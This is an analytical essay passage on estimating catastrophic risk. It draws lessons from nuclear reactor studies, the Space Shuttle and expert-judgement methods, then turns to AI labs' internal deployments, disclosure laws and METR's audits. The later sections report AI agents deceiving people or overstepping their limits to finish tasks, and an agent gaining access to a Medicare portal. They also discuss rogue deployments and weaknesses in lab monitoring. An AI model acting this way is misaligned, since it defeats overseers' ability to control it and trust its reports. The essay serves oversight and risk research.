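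The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, tried to do better by building the estimate up from parts. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed about 60 people, who spent three years and some $4 million on it. This kind of exercise was new, and according to a history from the American Nuclear Society, Hanauer, one of the people who had to decide on it, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

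The analysts drew two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree works backward from the failure of a whole system to the equipment breakdowns, such as in pumps and valves, and the mistakes by operators and maintenance crews that could cause it. Fault trees were useful because nobody had data on the failure of whole systems, but data did exist for parts such as pumps.

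A made-up example shows how the diagrams produce a number. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and emergency cooling then needs at least one of two pumps. Each pump fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, and this route leads to a core melt once in 10 million reactor-years. The analysts worked through thousands of such routes and added up the results, which came to one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year with 100 reactors running. They put the uncertainty in their accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

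If one pump failure in ten comes from something that stops both pumps, such as a flood in the room they share, both fail about once in 925 times, and the risk from this route is almost eleven times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Correlations between steps cause the same problem in estimates of AI risk.

The Commission asked an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study, and common-cause failures were among the main complaints. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Thin data and poor treatment of common causes could have made it too low, while the analysts could have made it too high by giving operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, as operators had done during a fire at the Browns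 Ferry plant. The group was sure only that the error bounds were too narrow, and it could not say by how much. It still judged the method of fault and event trees sound, though one member doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a very low figure.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on work for the electricity industry's research institute, agreed that the study's error bars were too small, by a factor of 13, but argued that its estimate of the average risk was most likely 12 times too high. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the Commission's statement that it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

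Accidents followed at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count these as three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 5,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate. They add that the first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, which makes the early rate ten times the prediction. However, stopping the count soon after an accident always makes the rate look worse.

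A fourfold error falls within the factor of five that Lewis's group had called too narrow. If Fukushima counts as three accidents, one for each reactor that melted, the error is nearly sevenfold and falls outside it. So few accidents are weak evidence, and Chernobyl was a different type of reactor from those in the study. The prediction of one in 20,000 implies 0.75 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. If that prediction were right, three or more would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The industry's defence looks worse, because a risk 12 times lower, applied to core melts, implies about 0.06 accidents.

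The study came within a factor of ten of the right frequency, but two of the three accidents happened in ways it had not included. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk. At Three Mile Island the operators lacked instruments that would have shown them what was wrong, and the study had left this out of its estimate of whether the core would get emergency cooling. At Chernobyl the operators took harmful actions of a kind that no risk analysis of the time covered.

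### The Space Shuttle

Insiders at NASA disagreed by a factor of 1,000 about the risk of losing a Shuttle, even though they had access to the same vehicle and test records. Managers put the risk at one in 100,000 per launch, and engineers put it at about one in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the *Challenger* accident, the physicist Richard Feynman tried to work out who was right. He pointed out that if the managers' figure were correct, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

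Feynman used earlier rocket flights as a reference class for the Shuttle. A safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 of them, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that 1 in 100 might be achievable with special care. The Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it *was* close to 1 or that it ought to be.

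For the main engines he made a rough estimate. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this gave a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. An independent consultant put the risk at 1 or 2 in 100, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, but engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000. An outsider who had decided to trust the engineers would still have had to choose between estimates that differed by a factor of more than thirty.

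Feynman also described how officials kept their low estimates of risk despite signs of danger. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters to a depth of one-third of their radius. Tests had shown that a seal failed only when the damage was three times as deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. But the designers had intended no erosion. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, which shows that the design has failed even if the bridge is still standing.

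NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two. If the risk had been one in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At one in 100, it would have been about 39%. The record favours the engineers' figure of one in 100 about as clearly as evidence in this field ever does, but even that figure was too low for the early flights. Drawing on 30 years of experience, NASA's analysts later put the risk on the first flight at one in 12. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and fell greatly only after events such as the two accidents made those causes obvious. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before *Challenger*'s last flight the true risk was about five times what even a detailed analysis would have shown.

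### When the argument itself may be wrong

A safety report can't include the chance that its own argument is mistaken, so someone else has to add it. Ord and colleagues derive a formula for this. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

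Each term is the product of two probabilities. With a vertical bar for "given", this becomes

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

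One in a thousand is, if anything, a generous error rate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers would still escape retraction. They divide errors into three kinds. A theory can be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. A model can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Or somebody can get the sums wrong, as when a mix-up between imperial and metric units cost NASA a Mars probe. All three have to be right:

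P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

For instance, if the three parts of an argument are 99%, 95% and 99.9% likely to be sound, the argument as a whole has about a 6% chance of containing an error.

Before a particle collider called RHIC opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would consume the planet, and put the risk below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere was about 0.3%, over a million times the limit they had calculated. The argument did contain a flaw, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, the Moon or visible stars, and people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. RHIC had been running for five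 years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed and corrected this. They put the risk lower, at less than one in a trillion, so correcting a flaw doesn't always raise the estimate.

The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the safety argument is flawed. In the example it was one in a thousand. If the reader had said one in a million, the total would have been two in a billion, and the correction would have doubled the original estimate instead of multiplying it by a thousand. Ord and colleagues admit that for the Large Hadron Collider, a later and more powerful machine, people have very little idea what this number should be, so they work backwards from the risk society would accept. If society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and 6.5 billion people are at stake, the total risk must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If one safety argument in 10,000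 of this quality is flawed, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they think anyone who claims it is that low owes an explanation.

A second argument that something is safe adds more confidence if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. One paper on the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate. It also argued that if such black holes didn't evaporate and were dangerous, ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars that still exist. A disaster would require both arguments to be wrong.

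The correction matters most for extreme estimates. A small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10%. An estimate of zero can only go up, so Prakash Narayanan's "literally zero" holds only if he is certain of his reasoning. Very high estimates come down. If someone's argument implies a 95% risk, but they allow a 30% chance that the argument is wrong and a 10% risk if it is, they should estimate the risk at 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 70%.

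### Testing the experts

When there is no adequate model, analysts have to rely on experts, and they usually average the experts' judgements. The statistician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts first and giving more weight to those who do well. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call this the best-known method of combining expert judgements that evaluates the experts' performance.

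The analyst asks each expert to estimate the quantity of interest and perhaps ten others from the same field whose true values the expert doesn't know but the analyst does, or soon will. For each quantity, the expert typically gives three numbers: one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the scale into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

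Suppose two invented experts, Ana and Ben, answer ten test questions on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, Ana answers 20, 50 and 80 every time, and Ben answers 40, 50 and 60. The true values are 15, 35, 42, 45, 48, 53, 57, 65, 75 and 88.

| True values falling | below the 5% figure | between it and the median | between the median and the 95% figure | above the 95% figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
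| Expected if well calibrated | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Ben claimed to be 90% sure of each range, and half the answers fell outside. The calibration score measures how badly the counts fit. With N questions, a share s of true values in each part and an expected share p, the analyst computes

2N × sum of s ln(s/p),

which is 0.89 for Ana and 10.6 for Ben. She then asks how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. By the standard approximation (a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom) the answer is 83% of the time for Ana and 1.4% for Ben. Those are their calibration scores, 0.83 and 0.014.

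Scoring calibration alone would reward an expert who gave uselessly wide ranges, so each expert also gets an information score, the sum of p ln(p/r), where r is the share of the whole scale that each part takes up. The score is higher when an expert concentrates her probability in a narrow range. Ana gets 0.23 and Ben, whose ranges are a third as wide, gets 1.15. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, which is 0.187 for Ana and 0.016 for Ben, so Ana gets 92% of the weight and Ben gets 8%.

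Ana and Ben now answer the question of interest, giving the same three numbers as before. Ana's answer implies a 35% chance that the true value is above 60, and Ben's implies 5%. Weighting them equally gives 20%, and Cooke's weights give about 33%. In practice, the analyst also tries different minimum calibration scores, dropping the experts who fall below each one, and keeps the minimum that gives the combined expert the best score.

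With only ten test questions, a single answer can change the weights substantially. If one true value had been 58 instead of 65, Ana's scores would be the same, but Ben's calibration score would be 0.10 and his weight would rise from 8% to 38%. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports a similar objection from Bolger and Rowe, who calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The test questions may also be related, so an expert who gets one wrong tends to get others wrong too. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this, and notes that the weights depend on the exact calibration scores and not just on the experts' ranking.

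Early comparisons favoured weighting experts by performance over a plain average, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they judged the results on the same questions that had set the weights, by the same scores. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Judged on the same questions, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the results on the rest, performance weights still won in 26, which would happen by luck only about one time in a thousand.

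That is decent evidence, though one of its two authors invented the method. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted answers were less well calibrated than the plain average, but they won because they were about twice as informative. Someone choosing where to build a factory may gladly accept that trade, but the plain average may be preferable to someone worried about a catastrophe at the far end of the range.

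In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, including Cooke, used expert judgement of this kind to estimate how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will raise the sea, which is hard to model. For a high-emissions scenario, a total rise of more than two metres by 2100 fell within the experts' 90% range. With warming of 5 °C, they gave a 5% chance that the ice sheets alone would add more than 7.5 metres by 2200. Allowing for links between the processes involved raised the estimates by roughly 15%. Nobody will know for decades how accurate these estimates are, which is usually true of AI forecasts too, but ice-sheet experts can at least be tested on questions about ice that already have known answers.

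### Nuclear war

Nuclear war is probably the closest to AI in how little evidence there is. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the yearly risk has been constant, the roughly 80 years since then are consistent with any value from zero to 3.7%, by the same reasoning as for the 200 reactor-years. At 3.7% a year, the chance of nuclear war within a century would be about 98%, so the record alone doesn't show whether the risk is negligible or nuclear war is almost certain within that time.

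The risk has not been constant either. The US Department of Defense requested the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), which examines the strengths and weaknesses of the ways people assess these risks. The report notes that the threats have changed with the leaders, capabilities and objectives of America's adversaries. Unlike a pump, whose failure rate is unaffected by the analysis, a government may act differently once it learns how its rival estimates the danger.

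Secrecy is another obstacle. The National Academies planned a second phase, on the role of risk analysis in US security strategy, as a classified report with an unclassified summary. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) is the abbreviated version released to the public.

### What AI can borrow

Price understates the difference between *Challenger* and AI when he calls it only one of degree. He argues that NASA's engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. They had no such trials of the Shuttle, but they had data from nearly 2,900 rocket flights, which was enough to show that management was wrong. Superhuman AI has no comparable reference class.

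Many small AI incidents can be counted, but nobody has a ratio for estimating the frequency of large ones from them, as there is for asteroids. A takeover may need abilities that today's systems lack entirely, in which case the number of incidents today is a poor guide to how likely a takeover is.

AI systems also change too fast for their failure rate to stabilize, since developers replace their leading models within months. Even the Shuttle, which kept roughly the same design for 30 years, became about 80% riskier when NASA changed how it applied insulating foam, according to the hindsight analysis that Benjamin and colleagues describe.

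Developers also can't count on learning from failure as rocket engineers did. Benjamin and colleagues find that the risk of losing a launch vehicle typically halved over the first 40 or so flights, because engineers removed each cause of failure after it appeared. This works only if someone can fix the problem before the next flight. It would work for AI failures that people can contain, but not for the permanent loss of control that they most want to avoid.

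Soviet engineers built the Molniya and Soyuz launchers under extreme time pressure, and the early risk of failure was about ten times what the known causes accounted for. For the American Atlas, built in less of a hurry, it was about three times. For Delta, which reused older technology, there was hardly any gap. Three families of rocket don't prove much, but they give some reason to expect more surprises from new technology that people build in a race. An outsider can't simply multiply a developer's estimate by ten, because the factor corrects estimates that already rest on known failures.

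Cooke's test questions would be easier to apply to AI. Anyone who offers a p(doom) could also give ranges for AI quantities that will be known within a year, such as test scores or the number of serious incidents, and publish the results. A good score wouldn't show that the forecaster is right about extinction, but if half the answers fell outside her 90% ranges, as they did for Ben, readers would have reason to doubt how sure she is about harder questions.

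Developers could state their confidence in the same way. A company that calls the risk from a new model very low could give three numbers: the risk if its safety argument is right, the chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk if it is wrong. If these were one in a million, one in 20 and one in 1,000, the total risk would be about one in 20,000, roughly fifty times the first number. All three would be guesses, but critics could dispute a specific one.

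Independent review probably has the best record of the methods here. Outsiders found the mistake in the RHIC argument and the overconfidence in the reactor study. Lewis's group complained that the reactor study was so hard to follow that proper peer review was nearly impossible, even though the group had spent a year on it, heard testimony, and had the cooperation of the regulator and the industry.

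## What outsiders cannot see, and what examiners with access found

Lewis's group could read the whole reactor study. But checking a claim about AI in the same way requires information that a few companies hold and mostly don't publish. Since early 2026, a handful of outside examiners have seen some of it, so there is now some evidence of how much everyone else is missing.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done most of this work. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Donations fund METR, and it accepts no payment from the companies, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the companies give it access to their models and credit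 to run them.

### What stays inside the companies

Some of the missing information is about models that nobody outside the laboratories has used. On 5 November 2026 METR revealed that Anthropic had three such models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and the other two between August and October. Anyone judging the company's progress that day by the models on sale was therefore at least three months out of date.

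The unreleased models were probably better than the released ones, though some of the evidence is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because staff had put little effort into them and because one person working faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

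Companies also use AI internally in ways that customers can't, a practice known as internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions of models, which developers design to comply with any request. Internal systems may also have permission to read the company's private code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Tests of the public product can therefore miss risks that the same underlying model poses inside the company. Outsiders can learn about a model on sale from users' complaints and from tests by researchers and rivals, but they get none of this information about a model used only in-house.

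Companies also have records of what their models do. Advanced models work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. A company can read these steps in full and may find a model planning to break a rule. It also knows which agents misbehaved last week, whether its monitoring caught them, and how long its agents usually run before a person looks at their work.

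Developers do volunteer some of this information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects examples. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex, and has outlined how it watches its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. Anthropic disclosed that staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development, after the company had spent 24 hours testing the model's alignment under stress.

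No standard tells companies what to report, though. Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it finds some?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

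The last question is the most useful for judging loss of control, because the answer is a number outsiders could track over time. A misaligned model that writes part of its successor's training process has more opportunity to do harm if nobody reads what it wrote.

Disclosure has drawbacks that critics of the companies tend to overlook. A description of safeguards can help someone get around them, and news that a rival has moved most of its computing power to automated research may start a race. A duty to publish unflattering findings could also discourage companies from looking for any. Charnock and colleagues think that publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted examiners would avoid most of these problems. They add that companies have little reason to mislead, since a written statement can be used against them if it later proves false. But this deterrent only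 works if somebody can discover that the statement was false, which they admit is hard without access.

### What the law brings out

Legislators have started to require some disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and take in more than $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has nearly the same provisions on internal use but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April 2026. In the European Union, duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out what its signatories must do.

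The table follows the comparison that Kwon and Casper made in January 2026, with the European deadlines from Charnock and colleagues.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public can read | The company's framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use; a report on each new model it releases | The same | The main documents go to the regulator |
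| What only a regulator sees | A summary every quarter of the risk from internal use | The same | The company's safety framework; a detailed report on a model once it goes on the market |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The public can read how a company says it will handle the risk from its internal models, but the company's assessment of that risk goes to a state office in confidence. The office gets only a summary, without the underlying test data, and neither American law sets up an independent check of whether the summary is right. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where the regulator's inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

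The laws' wording also leaves companies a good deal of freedom. Both state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. Each company also decides which changes to a model are big enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day through February. By March the system may be able to do far more, but the company owed no disclosure if it judged each change too small to matter. The next quarterly summary may reach the regulator after the company has changed the system again.

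European law may cover internal models, since it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", but this reading is untested. A bill in the US Congress would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and the model itself. But its penalty is a ban on releasing the model, which would do little to deter a company that doesn't plan to release it. Officials would also have to know that the model exists before they could ask for it.

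The laws do have some less obvious benefits. New York will require large developers to register, so officials will at least know whom to ask. California protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report concerns, and requires companies to give them an anonymous way to do so. These employees may be the only source for information a company would rather leave out of its summary. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* goes further and proposes a risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

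### How late the news can be

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, and the public found out later.

Even if the access came on the last day of June, the Australian government did not hear about it for 72 days. OpenAI took between 32 and 91 days to discover the access, then between 10 and 40 days to report it, depending on when in August it found out. Immediate detection could therefore have saved up to three months, compared with at most 40 days for immediate reporting.

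If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied, the report would have come at least a week earlier. California's 15-day deadline would have made a difference only if OpenAI learned of the access before 26 August. But these laws require reports to state officials, not to a foreign government, and only about what they define as critical safety incidents, which may not include getting into a portal. A deadline also doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident.

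This matters to anyone judging the risk by counting incidents. A count made in July or August would have missed the Medicare case, and a count made today probably misses other incidents. Outsiders can partly allow for this by treating the most recent months as incomplete, as epidemiologists do with recent deaths. Epidemiologists, however, know roughly how late their reports usually are.

### Four companies let examiners in

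METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the first assessment of internal AI use across several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. They also shared private information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which private facts could be published, and then wrote the public report.

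METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. This is close to loss of control, but people might still be able to regain control once they noticed. METR divided the problem into means, motive and opportunity.

As for means, the agents were good at tasks where progress is easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that they completed software projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. An agent would need all three to stay hidden from its own developer.

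The findings on motive are more mixed. When agents faced a hard task, they routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish it or to appear to have finished it, sometimes egregiously. But outside artificial test scenarios, METR knew of no case where an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The arguments for catastrophe that Carlsmith and others make depend mainly on power-seeking, so the absence of such cases is somewhat reassuring. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because an agent bad at stealth and strategy might have little to gain from seeking power even if it had the wrong aims.

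Opportunity depends on the companies' safeguards. Their monitoring caught many instances of bad behaviour, but its quality varied and a skilled attacker could defeat some of it. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring found several new weaknesses. METR still thought current models would find it very hard to exploit such weaknesses, because they have to reason in writing to do hard tasks and the company can read what they write.

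METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden one of significant size from a company actively investigating, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The Hugging Face attack, four months after the assessment ended, roughly fits the pattern METR described, although one case can't confirm it.

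An outsider could already have learned from the companies' published test reports that agents cheat on hard tasks, but could not have tested the best internal models or known how well monitoring worked in practice. METR also had to take some things on trust. It relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If a company had done so, the chains of thought would be a less reliable guide to what its models were doing.

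METR is unusually open about the terms it accepted. Any company could leave the exercise without public notice before approving private information for the report, so readers can't know whether others took part besides the four that finished. Companies could remove or anonymize private information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", because it depends on good relations with the companies. A reader commenting on the summary said the evaluator needs this relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

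These terms give readers more reason to doubt some findings than others. METR's overall conclusion about rogue deployments is probably affected least, because the companies had no right to approve the public report and METR stands by it. The report is less reliable on which company has the worst safeguards, and its omission of a particular problem is very weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist.

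### What examiners found at Anthropic in the autumn

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its next big publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was narrower but went deeper. It examines how much AI is speeding up AI development at one company, so it doesn't replace a second assessment of all four companies.

METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

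METR's main finding is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is an index combining many test scores, on which progress since October 2025 had run at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is equivalent to between 18 and 34 months of progress at the earlier rate in a year.

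METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research, and Infobae reports its very uncertain estimate as 80%. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, then without AI's help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that the company hadn't released. Thezvi argues that anyone who looked only at public models could still have claimed that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The faster pace also makes any gap between internal and public models more important, because three months at double speed now bring as much progress as six months did before.

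The true acceleration could be smaller for several reasons. The index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and AI may be improving less at the messier work that research also involves. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. METR saw no sign of a shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of these obstacles changed several times as it received more detail.

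Outsiders can check very little of this. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a fair point if the worry is a race, but the cuts also serve Anthropic's business interests, as McCandlish acknowledged when he called the material commercially sensitive.

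When the evidence for a conclusion is missing, a reader can ask whether the examiner had some other reason to reach it. METR relies on Anthropic for access, which might tempt it to favor the company. Its finding that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast could be favorable, since Scripps News reports that the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may like to hear it. METR's staff also joined an organization that exists because its founders worry about AI, which might tempt them to be harsh instead. However, thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes the finding more credible than if it had matched their prediction.

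METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, which ordinary outsiders cannot do. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

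The public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", may well have been true, but few readers would guess from it that one of the company's own indicators was within 2% of that factor, or that the company thought it might already have passed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public report could therefore have misled outsiders about how close the company was to that threshold, though not about the immediate danger.

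METR had been more critical of an earlier report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models automating research posed very little catastrophic risk, and found that the argument did not adequately support the conclusion. Anyone who had relied on that argument therefore needed another reason to believe the risk was low. The finding didn't show that the risk was high, and Lewis's group had made much the same point about a flawed safety argument for reactors.

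### Examiners on the inside

Since September, the companies have promised to let examiners stay. Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies in an essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman said he supported the idea. Anthropic has made the most visible progress. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

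METR may publish without Anthropic's approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR can then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. On paper this is a large improvement on the November assessment, where Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Whether the terms hold in practice will be clearer once METR has published something that Anthropic dislikes.

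OpenAI had tried something similar before it made its promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they worked under escort, on devices that stayed in the building, and that they saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the examiners haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could cut sensitive information from the summary, and the examiners had no right to reveal whether it had done so. METR and Redwood expect more transparency next time.

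Unless examiners can disclose that material was cut from their report, readers can't tell whether the report is complete. If examiners must announce every important cut, a report without such a notice is evidence that nothing important is missing.

The other difficulty is keeping evaluators independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a business group together. In an open letter responding to plans of this kind, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should be an embedded evaluator while doing other significant business with the same company. METR avoids that conflict, but it can't examine everyone. Barnes has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers even though it has raised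 the money.

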